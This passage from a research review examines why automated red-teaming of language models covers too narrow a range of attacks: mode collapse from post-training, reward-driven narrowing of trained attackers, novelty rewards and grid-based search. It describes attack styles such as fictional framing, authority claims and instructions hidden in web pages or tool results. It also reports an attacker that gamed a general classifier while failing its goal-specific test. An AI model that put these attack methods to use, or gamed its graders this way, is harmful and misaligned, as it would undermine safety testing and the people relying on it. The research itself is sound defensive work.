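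The separate measures in *PSI-Bench* also point toward assistant training. If safety training made simulated patients cheer up too soon, the models that scored worst overall might also score worst on mood. Under PATIENT-Ψ, GPT-4.1 mini ranked second of seven models on how closely its mood followed the human pattern, but fifth overall, mainly because its vocabulary was too rich for a depressed person. All seven models had been through post-training, however, so these scores can't rule out safety training as a cause of the early recovery they all showed.

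Steenstra and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Pro partly because they could adjust its safety filters to allow talk of self-harm and substance use. Loosening the filters lets more of the model's output through but doesn't undo its training, so the model could still make the simulated patients too reasonable.

No published study appears to isolate the simulator's safety training as the cause of any of these faults. Here too, a developer could test this by comparing the released and helpful-only versions of one model, recording when each simulated patient first mentions danger and when the patient's mood improves.

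### Users these tests still miss

People who hide or deny that they are in danger are probably the hardest to test. VERA-MH varies how much its simulated users disclose, but nobody can tell whether they conceal suicidal thoughts convincingly, because there is no good record of how real people conceal them from a chatbot. Simulated patients who write little and show little emotion are also scarce, judging by how few neutral messages Hoang and colleagues' simulated patients sent.

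Some delusions concern the chatbot itself. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticizes Nicholls and colleagues for leaving these out and adds them to its own test. A user who thinks the chatbot is sending secret messages poses a different problem from one who only confides in it, because any reply can become part of the delusion.

VERA-MH is in English and mostly reflects people and values in the United States. Belli and colleagues warn against simply translating it by machine, because the indirect ways people refer to suicide differ between cultures. Weilnhammer and colleagues say their profiles can't show whether chatbots treat men and women differently, and that culture, education and age affect how symptoms appear.

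*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) searches for 28 kinds of harmful behavior by a chatbot counselor, such as encouraging dependence or blaming the client, and reports success rates above 90% against all eight chatbots tested. Its grid classifies the chatbot's behavior but has no axis for the kind of patient. GPT-4o mini played all 58 client profiles, so the search could fill every cell without including a client who lies about being fine.

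## How post-training reduces variety

A developer can easily add a client who lies about being fine, but a generator that always accepts the role may still play nearly the same man in each of 200 runs. For example, he might always blame work for his tiredness, make a joke and change the subject. The test would then miss the many other ways real people hide despair.

This is mode collapse. The generator hasn't refused or softened anything, and each conversation looks fine on its own, so people can notice the fault only by comparing conversations. Several causes of mode collapse have little to do with safety, starting with how developers use rewards.

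### How a small difference in reward grows

In preference training, a developer rewards a model for answers that people or other models prefer. If only the reward counted, a model would do best by always giving the highest-scoring answer. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, point out that repeating a single answer is optimal even when several tie for the highest score, because moving all the probability to one of them does not lower the expected reward.

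Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it was before this stage. If *p*₀(*a*) is the reference model's probability of writing attack *a*, *p*(*a*) is the trained model's probability and *r*(*a*) is the reward, training tries to maximize

Σ *p*(*a*)*r*(*a*) − β Σ *p*(*a*) ln(*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*))

The first sum is the average reward. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the probabilities have moved, and β sets the size of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one attack to another can't improve the total, so *r*(*a*) − β ln(*p*(*a*)/*p*₀(*a*)) must be the same for every attack. Rearranging gives

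*p*(*a*) = *p*₀(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when two attacks are compared:

*p*(*a*)/*p*(*b*) = (*p*₀(*a*)/*p*₀(*b*)) × exp((*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))/β)

Suppose one attack flatters the chatbot and another feigns confusion. They are equally likely before training, but the flattering one earns 1 point more. If β is 0.1, the value Lanchantin and colleagues used, the odds after training are *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, in favor of flattery. If β were 1, the odds would be only 2.7 to 1.

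A moderate preference can produce a difference of 1 point. In the model of preferences behind direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected answers, that difference means raters choose the flattering attack about 73% of the time.

Under the penalty, two attacks with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every option the reference model could produce keeps some probability. The formula does guarantee this, but the probability can be too small to help a tester. At odds of 22,000 to 1 against the confused user, a developer who generated 1,000 attacks would have about a 4% chance of seeing that user even once.

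Jiancong Xiao and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which training almost ignores what a minority prefers. If 60% of raters prefer the flattering attack and 40% the confused one, the rewards differ by only 0.41. With β at 0.1, the odds become 58 to 1 in favor of the flattering attack, and the confused one appears 1.7% of the time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward is what reduces variety, so the penalty only counteracts this effect and needs careful tuning.

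In practice, training often stops well short of these odds. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured variety in Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with one pass of DPO over 60,000 preference pairs, with β at 0.1. DPO reduced the average number of distinct answers out of ten from 8.63 to 8.01. The formula gives the direction and end point of training, but it can't predict how repetitive a particular generator will be.

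### Why familiar attacks gain the most

Preference training tends to favor answers that were already common. *Verbalized Sampling* (2026) attributes this to "typicality bias", meaning that people rate familiar text more highly. If the bias has strength α, the reward becomes *r*(*a*) + α ln *p*₀(*a*), where *r*(*a*) now stands for the attack's real merit. Putting this into the formula gives

*p*(*a*) ∝ *p*₀(*a*)ᵞ exp(*r*(*a*)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

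When two attacks have equal merit, training raises the original odds between them to the power γ. If γ is 2, an attack that was ten times as likely as the other becomes a hundred times as likely. A generator asked for a fraudster would therefore produce the most familiar kind more often, even if raters thought an unusual one was equally good.

The paper measured the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model measured typicality. Part of this effect could be a preference for clear writing, which is often typical too. Combining an α of 0.57 with a β of 0.1 would give a γ of 6.7, but that figure isn't reliable because the study measured typicality per token (a word or piece of a word),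 while the formula uses the whole text. The positive α matters more because it means preference data can narrow a generator's range of outputs without containing any examples about safety.

### Base models compared with assistants

Liu compared the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each model answered every question ten times, and Liu grouped answers that shared many pairs of letters. The base model gave an average of 9.26 distinct answers per question, and the assistant gave 3.58. The assistant gave essentially one answer to 28.5% of the questions, while the base model did so for 1%.

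Much of this gap depends on the length of the answers. Liu had cut them off at 40 tokens, and when the limit was raised to 200 on 50 of the questions, the assistant's average rose from 3.02 distinct answers to 8.30. Short answers are more likely to overlap, so the longer ones didn't necessarily contain more ideas. When Liu compared short answers to all 790 questions by meaning instead of letters, the share of questions with only one distinct answer rose from 40% to 79%. Other assistants repeated themselves less, with a small Llama model averaging 7.27 distinct answers and a Mistral model 7.87. These questions also have right answers, so an assistant may repeat an answer because it is correct.

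*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used open-ended requests from WildChat, where repetition is harder to excuse. In ten answers, the base version of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) gave an average of 8.13 different kinds, 3.15 times as many as the assistant version's 2.58. But the assistant's answers scored 7.62 for quality and the base model's 1.28, which the paper describes as 5.95 times higher quality. That ratio shouldn't be taken literally, because the scores come from a reward model with an arbitrary zero point. Still, some of the base model's extra variety probably came from bad answers.

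The evidence on attacks specifically is thinner. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) compared opening messages for hostile conversations. Messages written by people were more varied, with an average embedding distance of 0.84, compared with 0.74 and 0.77 for two models from Mistral. The models' messages also repeated more wording, with self-BLEU scores of about 3.4, compared with 1.8 for the human-written messages. Multi-Jail, an existing attack collection, was more repetitive still, at 4.22. The comparison included no base models, so it did not test the effect of post-training.

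### Which stage removes the variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of variety stage by stage through the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from each of 13 versions, on 15 tasks including arithmetic, news summaries and stories. Their main measure was the average embedding distance between answers.

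| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Ordinary assistant | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety. The first two models went through the same three stages and ended with similar variety, but they lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the reasoning model learned from the answers of only two other models. The ordinary assistant started from the fine-tuned reasoning model and then learned from a wider mix of sources. On a typical task it recovered 40% of the lost variety, which left more for DPO to remove.

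The third row complicates the simple account of rewards. These models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and kept nearly all their variety. The reasoning model's variety even rose slightly during reinforcement learning, although that stage had no KL penalty. One explanation is that reinforcement learning didn't directly reward most of the 15 tasks. On grade-school arithmetic, which it did reward directly, the ordinary assistant lost 37% of the base model's variety during reinforcement learning.

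Post-training mainly reduced variety in meaning. When the reasoning model wrote stories, its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who tracked only the wording would have thought that post-training had increased variety. A judge model also rated the trained models' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. Reading a few good attacks would therefore not reveal that the rest were much the same.

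Some of the drop in variety was an improvement, because it came from models making fewer mistakes. On one programming task, this explained most of the drop, and only 38% remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted correct answers alone. On a test of following instructions exactly, 83% remained. Attacks don't have a right answer in this sense, so this check doesn't apply directly to them.

Liu, by contrast, attributes the loss of variety mainly to DPO. In Zephyr, the number of questions with a single distinct answer, out of 200, rose from 0 in the base model to 3 (1.5%) after supervised fine-tuning and 8 (4.0%) after DPO. But the average number of distinct answers fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01. In Tülu 3, the average rose from 9.02 to 9.31 after the later stages. These results support Liu's broader point that the loss depends on the training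 recipe, but not the claim that DPO is the main cause.

### Signs of repetition before post-training

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that post-training mostly brings out preferences that a model already has. They asked several versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 one hundred open-ended questions, 50 times each. After supervised fine-tuning, answers to most questions were already very similar, and later stages increased the similarity only slightly. Nearly the same questions drew the most uniform answers at each stage.

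Liu found about nine distinct answers in ten from Tülu 3 at this stage, while Fortier and colleagues saw answers that read like paraphrases of one another. They asked different questions, but much of the disagreement probably arises because Liu counted shared letters while Fortier and colleagues compared meanings.

They then tested what supervised fine-tuning can add. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated subjects, and asked it for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For most of these topics, the model favored one metaphor, such as time as a river, although none of the new training examples had suggested it. Adding one example of a topic's favorite raised that metaphor's share to between 48% and 92%. But when the added example described time as a sandwich, the model kept describing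 it as a river. The sandwich metaphor became common only when the training data included five to seven copies of that example.

A prompt alone could produce similar repetition in base models. When Fortier and colleagues gave the base model the start of a sentence to finish, its metaphors for time were varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When they began the prompt with "Sure! Happy to help", 87% of its metaphors were of time as a river. For the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3, the most common metaphor was time as a thief, at 85% and 76%.

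This is good evidence that base models can become repetitive, but weaker evidence that they would do so when writing attacks. The experiments used only one kind of writing and five topics, and *hope* produced much less agreement than *time*. A base model's pretraining data may also include many chatbot answers, so the cheerful opening could simply lead it to imitate a chatbot. Testers should therefore check how they prompt a base model, since a prompt that sounds like an assistant may lead it to write like one.

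### Willing generators that repeat themselves

Karouzos and colleagues measured losses of variety across all 15 tasks, including arithmetic and news summaries, which gave the model almost nothing to refuse. A model can therefore produce repetitive output even when it is willing to write anything. Safety training may reduce variety further on dangerous subjects, but the study doesn't isolate its effect, and the fine-tuning and preference data both included safety examples.

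A persona experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues is a clearer case. They asked the released Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) 10,000 times for a random person with a first name, a city of birth and a job. More than 10% of these people were called Astrid. The team then trained the model with DPO, using a reward that checked only whether the output was in the correct format. The personas became less varied, even though the reward didn't favor any name. This training had nothing to do with harm, but a developer who used the model to invent users for a red-team test would still have got fewer kinds of people.

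Removing safety training should therefore make a generator refuse less often, but it won't necessarily make the attacks more varied. A helpful-only model that has learned from the same two teachers and the same raters' preferences may refuse none of 1,000 requests for a cult recruiter and still produce the same charismatic man with a meditation retreat each time. Conversely, a model that refuses half its requests could write varied attacks for the other half. Developers need to measure the refusal rate and the variety of the attacks separately, preferably within each cell of the grid.

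### Models that vary too much

A generator meant to represent real people can also vary too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared models with people using the chance that two independent answers match, Σ *p*(*a*)², where *p*(*a*) is the share of answers that are *a*. It divided the model's figure by the human one, so a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it varies more than people do.

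Four small assistant models answered questions from three large social surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three repeated themselves too often, with typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, began close to the human level. The team also gave models a programming task and compared the structure of their programs with that of programs people had submitted. Two Gemma models were too uniform, and two Qwen models were too varied. The same model can therefore need more variety for one task and less for another.

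Training on human answers brought the ratio closer to the human level, whether it started too high or too low. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, the typical ratio for every model and survey came within 10% of that level. Training on fewer examples could make the ratio worse. For example, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it recovered. A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that the answers are right, though. If 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, a model that says yes 30% of the time and no 70% of the time also has a ratio of 1.

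Matching human variety works for a red-team test that estimates how often a chatbot will fail in public, but not for a stress test that needs a higher share of rare users than the public has.

### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest remedy is to raise the temperature setting, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. This helps only partly. In a small test, Liu raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5, and the share of questions with only one distinct answer fell from 62% to 38%.

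*Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking a model for five answers at once, along with their probabilities. The reasoning is that the most likely response to a request for one coffee joke is a particular joke, while the most likely response to a request for five is a list of several different jokes. The paper tested this on about ten models, with 30 answers per prompt, and measured variety by embedding distance on a scale from 0 to 100.

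| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers at once | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking for five answers at once produced most of the improvement, and the probabilities added less. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from the probabilities. It asked two models for up to 100 answers to simple questions with many possible answers. Adding probabilities changed the share of possible answers the models covered by between −5.7 and +6.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt.

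The method may also make simulated users less compliant. In one test in *Verbalized Sampling*, models played people being urged to give to charity. When the models had several candidate replies to choose from at each turn, the simulated people resisted more and sometimes changed their minds, and their donations were closer to those of real participants. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model trained on the human conversations. The simulated people still wrote more complicated sentences than the real ones.

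The main experiments in *Verbalized Sampling* covered creative writing, dialogue, synthetic data and question answering, so they don't show whether asking a model for several attacks at once would give a red-team test a wider range of attacks.

Another approach at the sampling stage is Wang and colleagues' BACo, which switches between a base model and its assistant version as they write. In one version, the base model chooses the next word when its predictions include several plausible options, and the assistant takes over for words that hold a sentence together, such as "and" or "if". The best version improved on the strongest alternative by 21.3% on a combined measure of variety and quality. The tests covered instructions, dialogue and creative writing, not attacks. Developers have both models in house, so they could try it, but they would need to check whether the assistant's word choices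 brought back its refusals or polite manner.

### Training for variety

Lanchantin and colleagues instead changed which answers the model learns from. Ordinary preference training contrasts the best answer with the worst. Their method, DivPO, first sorts a pool of answers by quality, then rewards the rarest of the good ones and penalizes the most common of the bad ones. In the persona test, all correctly formatted personas counted as equally good, so the model learned to prefer uncommon names, cities and jobs. Its personas were up to 45.6% more varied than those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on its own newly generated answers, with no loss of quality. In a story-writing task, variety rose by 74.6%.

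The persona result could be useful to red-teamers, who often need a long list of invented users. But personas with different names and cities can still be the same kind of attacker, and the experiment didn't check whether they would behave differently in conversation.

Other methods change the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so rare successes count for more. Two attacks with rewards of 2 and 1 would then have odds of about 2 to 1, instead of the enormous odds in the earlier example. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give different kinds of answer in response to special markers. *PRISM* (2026) also lets users control variety, and tests this on mathematics and programming.

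Researchers have tried related ideas on red-team attackers. According to the survey in *FoeGlass* (2026), they have rewarded attackers for randomness, penalized prompts that resemble one another, and replaced the usual training with GFlowNets, which left about a fifth to a quarter of the attack grid empty in the comparison described earlier. These attackers were trained to succeed, and their repetition comes largely from the reward for success, so the experiments don't show how well the same methods would work on an assistant that is only prompted to play a user.

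## How rewarding successful attacks narrows the attacker

Developers who want stronger attacks often train the generator on its own successful attacks. This makes its attacks repetitive, which is the main alternative to safety training as an explanation for why red-team tests are narrow.

### The training loop

In each round of training, the attacker writes several attacks for a harmful goal, such as getting a chatbot to explain tax fraud. The judge marks which ones succeed, and the training algorithm then updates the attacker.

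One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attack with the others written for the same goal. If attack *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / *s*

where *m* is the average reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the attack more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the attacker writes ten attacks for the tax-fraud goal. Six present the request as fiction, and three of those succeed. Four claim authority, and one of those succeeds. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each success has an advantage of +1.22 and each failure −0.82. The advantages add up to +1.22 for the attacks that use fiction and −1.22 for those that claim authority. The next batch will probably contain more fiction and fewer claims of authority,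 even though one in four of those claims succeeded.

The formula does not reward variety. If all ten attacks use the same trick and succeed, every advantage is zero, and training does not push the attacker to try anything else. Dividing by *s* also magnifies rare successes. One success among 16 attacks has an advantage of about 3.9, so the attacker may start repeating a lucky first success.

### AdvGRPO and its fictional framings

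In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train both the attacker and the target, or defender. Their method, AdvGRPO, can train the attacker alone or alternate between the two. The attackers started as released Qwen assistants with 7 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 scored the defender's answers and also whether each attack kept to its goal, followed the strategy in the attacker's instructions and read coherently.

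Rewards can restore attacks lost to refusal, even if they later reduce the variety of those attacks. Before training, the reasoning model Qwen3.5-9B had no success against GPT-4.1 on goals from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. The team had noticed that reasoning models often recognize an adversarial task while reasoning and hold back, so it rewarded reasoning that committed to the attack. After training, the success rate was 79.1%.

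After 200 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter attacker presented almost every request as material for a work of fiction and varied only the phrasing. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to keep the model's word choices more random. The first, a bonus for randomness in the first five tokens, raised the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. With this bonus, the attacker used professional settings as well as fictional ones, which the team regards as a surface change. A somewhat larger bonus made the text incoherent. The second method kept the randomness steady but barely changed the embedding distance or the success rate.

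This comparison has no untrained attacker, so it can't show how much variety the training removed. The attackers also earned part of their reward for following a set strategy, which may have made their attacks even less varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training with several sets of instructions but didn't try it.

Training against a narrow attacker may also leave a defender weak against unfamiliar attacks. Training against the 14-billion-parameter attacker cut the defender's rate of harmful answers by at least 75% on three safety benchmarks. On HarmBench, for example, the rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the attacker's narrow range may explain the smaller improvement. That is plausible, since a defender learns only from the attacks used in its training,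 but they didn't train another defender against a more varied attacker. A rival method, AdvGame, reached 10.3% on DAN, but its whole training algorithm is different, so the comparison doesn't show whether a more varied attacker would help.

### Measuring how much variety remains

Chris Tava, also at Microsoft, set out to reproduce this narrowing in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The attacker was the released Qwen2.5 assistant with 14 billion parameters, and the defender was Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful behaviors and received a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Tava trained the defender after every second attacker update.

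After each update, the attacker also wrote eight attacks for each of 26 other behaviors, which Tava used only for measurement. If *d*(*b*, *u*) is the average embedding distance between the attacks for behavior *b* after update *u*, Attack Diversity Retention is

ADR(*u*) = Σ *d*(*b*, *u*) / Σ *d*(*b*, 0), summed over behaviors

ADR divides the trained attacker's spread by the untrained attacker's. A value of 1 means the attacker has kept all its original variety, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter. The experimenter supplies the list of behaviors, so the attacker can't drop a kind of harm, and ADR measures only how varied its attempts at each behavior are.

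After 24 updates, three runs had ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the share of behaviors on which the first attack beat the original defender rose from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%. In two runs ADR rose before it fell, to 1.41 after one update and 1.66 after two, so a developer who checked early would have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

Part of the decline occurred because the attacks got longer. They grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the ADRs were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also ended the training after seeing that the measure was low in every run, so the reported uncertainty is somewhat too small.

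ADR also can't show any variety that safety training had already removed, because its starting point here is a released assistant.

### Where the narrowing begins

A changing defender could cause the narrowing by blocking one attack after another until few still work. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested this with three runs. The first kept the defender fixed, the second trained it as before, and the third also trained it but halved the attacker's learning rate, which makes each update smaller. The success rates below are all against the original defender.

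| | Defender trained | Defender fixed | Defender trained, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| ADR after 24 updates, adjusted for length | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

The attacker facing a fixed defender narrowed first, so narrowing doesn't require a changing defender. By the end, the first two runs were too close to tell apart. Tava concludes that training the defender delayed the narrowing by about six updates but didn't prevent it.

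The delay is less certain than the narrowing. The first two runs differed by 0.16 after two updates, before either defender had changed. The fixed-defender run also began with two unusually large updates. Its 0.891 looks high, since the three runs in the first study had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at the same point. If the average of all four runs is used instead, the gap at 12 updates is about 0.27 rather than 0.40.

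Tava then looked for the stage where the narrowing begins. In all 72 attacker updates of the first study, including the first, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks on the same behaviors. The reward therefore favored a narrower set than the attacker was producing. The 72 comparisons come from only three runs, so they are far from independent. In the second study, an attack succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often if the most similar attack in the previous batch had succeeded, and the difference was about the same with a fixed defender.

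Late in the run with a trained defender, between 83% and 88% of the training attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time, while other attacks succeeded 52% of the time. The attacker had nearly abandoned those other attacks because one kind worked slightly better. The claims of authority in the worked example show a similar pattern. A measure based on overlapping three-word sequences barely changed during training, so a developer relying on it would have missed the narrowing.

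Copying lucky first successes can't fully explain the narrowing. In the three older runs, groups with a single success supplied roughly half of the positive advantage at first but less than 8% by the end, when the attacks were still becoming more alike. In one of those runs, the mix of strategies became more balanced while attacks that shared a strategy and a behavior became more similar.

The second study had only one run per condition. Tava planned only two measurements in advance, the total change in ADR by update 12 and its slope over updates 3 to 12, so the rest is exploratory. One embedding model measured every distance and one judge decided every success, so the favored attacks may exploit a quirk of the judge rather than the defender. The link from reward to repetition is partly inferred, because Tava didn't measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely.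 In the older runs, the strategies overrepresented among successes did not reliably become more common in the next batch.

The attacker was the same safety-trained assistant throughout, so neither study tests whether safety training affects the narrowing. Safety training could have made it worse, had no effect, or left the attacker with less variety to lose.

### Attackers without safety training

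Older experiments show that an attacker can narrow badly without any safety training. The base model Gopher, which kept asking about invisibility, is one example. Beutel and colleagues provide a better one, because they started from a model with assistant training but no safety guardrails, chosen so that it wouldn't refuse to attack. Prompted without further training, it succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo only 1% of the time and had an embedding-based diversity score of 0.24. After training for success alone, it succeeded 96% of the time, and its diversity score fell to 0.02.

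Wang and colleagues, who built the grid of 14 harms and 11 attack styles, found a milder effect with GPT-2 as the attacker. After learning from example attacks, GPT-2 filled 60%, 69% and 73% of the grid against three different targets. After further training that rewarded only success, it filled 58%, 58% and 68%. Its coverage fell against at least two of the targets, even though the training was meant to find more failures.

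So this kind of narrowing can happen without safety training. How much safety training adds to it is unknown, because nobody appears to have put the base, helpful-only and released versions of one model through the same attack training. That experiment should report coverage as well as ADR. Suppose the released version starts with 60 kinds of attack and ends with 30, while the helpful-only version starts with 90 and also ends with 30. The released version has kept half its variety and the helpful-only version a third, but a developer would get the same coverage from both.

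### Attacks too rare to earn a reward

Reward training can only strengthen an attack that appears at least once during training. Each run in Tava's first study used 36,864 training attacks. An attack with a one-in-a-million chance of being generated each time would have had less than a 4% chance of appearing in a run.

The attacker can still reach rare attacks in steps if each new attack makes similar ones more likely. This works less well when the attacks in between all fail, because they get no reward. Safety training might create such gaps by making the attacker unlikely to write about a whole subject. For each proposed remedy for narrowing, we should therefore check whether it keeps the variety the attacker began with and whether it can reach attacks the attacker never wrote.

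### Rewards for novelty

The most direct remedy is to pay the attacker for being different. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added a reward for attacks unlike those already written. If *φ*(*x*) is the embedding of attack *x*, one part of this reward is

*B*(*x*) = −Σ cos(*φ*(*x*), *φ*(*x*′)), summed over all earlier attacks *x*′

A second part discourages repeated wording, and a third rewards randomness. The attacker, a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters, found at least as many successful attacks as one trained only for success, and its attacks were more varied. Raising the temperature of the success-only attacker also increased variety, but far less than the novelty reward did. Keeping the success-only attacker closer to its starting model increased variety too, but produced fewer successes.

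The novelty reward can also lead an attacker to prompts whose answers the judge wrongly scores as toxic. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic answers from a Llama 2 chatbot trained to avoid them. In the main examples, though, the answers are odd but polite. One says that college football isn't a real activity, and the judge gives it a 51% chance of being toxic. Another tells the user that a language model can't realistically become a doctor, and the judge gives it a 94% chance. Attacks like these add variety to the results without revealing any danger.

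Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DiveR-CT*, identified another weakness. Suppose the attacker has written 10,000 similar attacks and then finds one that is very different. Repeating it hardly changes its overall similarity to the history, so it keeps earning a high novelty reward. DiveR-CT instead compares each attack only with its 16 nearest neighbors, so after 16 repeats all the neighbors are copies and it no longer earns a novelty reward.

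DiveR-CT also stops rewarding the attacker for ever more harmful answers. The attacker maximizes variety as long as its average success score stays above a threshold, and the algorithm gives success more weight when the score drops too low. At success rates of 87% to 89%, the diversity of wording, measured as 1 − self-BLEU, was 0.04 for an attacker trained only for success, 0.57 for Hong and colleagues' method and 0.75 for DiveR-CT. Diversity of meaning, measured as average embedding distance, was 0.03, 0.36 and 0.38. Most of the gain in diversity of meaning therefore came from adding a novelty reward, and the difference between the two novelty methods was within the variation between runs.

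Novelty rewards can gradually move an attacker beyond its usual range, but they don't show what is missing, because they compare new attacks only with the attacker's own earlier ones. The judge also limits which attacks the attacker can find. Zhao and colleagues found attacks related to cybersecurity only after switching to a safety classifier that covered more topics. The attacks found with the first classifier had scored well for variety even though they left out that subject entirely.

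### Generated goals and repeated attempts

Beutel and colleagues assigned the attacker its goals instead of letting it choose them. A language model wrote a long list of goals, or extracted them from attacks people had written, and wrote a yes-or-no test for each. The attacker received one goal and a simple example attack, then made several attempts in a row. Its reward was the product of its scores for success, brevity, and either similarity to the example (on the first attempt) or difference from its earlier attempts (on later ones), so a high score on one couldn't make up for failing on another.

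To make later attempts differ in style as well as subject, the team removed the part of each embedding attributable to the goals and measured differences in what was left. The table gives the results against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Attacker | Success | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Hong and colleagues' novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
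| Generated goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, repeated attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The novelty reward did much worse here than in the two studies described above, and its success rate varied widely between runs. Beutel and colleagues also write that its attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader. GPT-4 Turbo was a much harder target than the small models in those two studies, which may have left less room for exploration.

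Generated goals can introduce subjects that the attacker would not otherwise try, especially when the goals come from people. But they only broaden the attacks if the attacker pursues them, and in this experiment it mostly didn't. Half of its success reward came from a general moderation classifier and half from a test specific to the assigned goal, and it learned to satisfy the classifier. Answers passed the goal-specific test only 15% of the time with single attempts and 3% with repeated ones. A developer who filled in a grid from the list of goals would have greatly overstated coverage.

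The problem did not arise in the team's other task, in which the attacker hid instructions in web pages or tool results and the goal's own test was the only measure of success. In that task, the attacker rewarded for new styles succeeded 35% of the time, and its diversity was 0.20, close to the untrained attacker's 0.23.

### Searching for attacks cell by cell

Quality-diversity search, a method from evolutionary computing, uses a grid to direct the attacker. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applied it to attacks on language models. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it, each cell in the grid is for one combination of features, such as a kind of harm and a style of attack. The system picks a stored attack and a cell to fill, and a language model rewrites the attack to fit that cell. A judge then decides whether the new attack should replace the one already there. The idea is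 that an attack that works for one crime may need only small changes to work for another.

Repeating a favorite attack gains nothing in this system, because each cell holds only one attack and a new one can only replace it. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several attacks in each cell. Against one target it produced 10,418 different prompts, compared with 100 under the one-attack limit. Many of those prompts can share a cell, so the total doesn't measure coverage.

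Wang and colleagues used the grid to train attackers instead of rewriting individual prompts. Their method gives each attacker a cell and a reward of

*r* = *P*(harm) × *P*(style) × *P*(unsafe)

The first two terms are the judges' probabilities that the attack belongs to the assigned harm and style, and the third is the probability that the target's answer is unsafe. A successful attack with the wrong harm or style gets little reward, so the attacker can't ignore its assignment as easily as Beutel and colleagues' attacker did. Four attackers divide the styles among themselves, and each periodically takes over the styles it writes most often.

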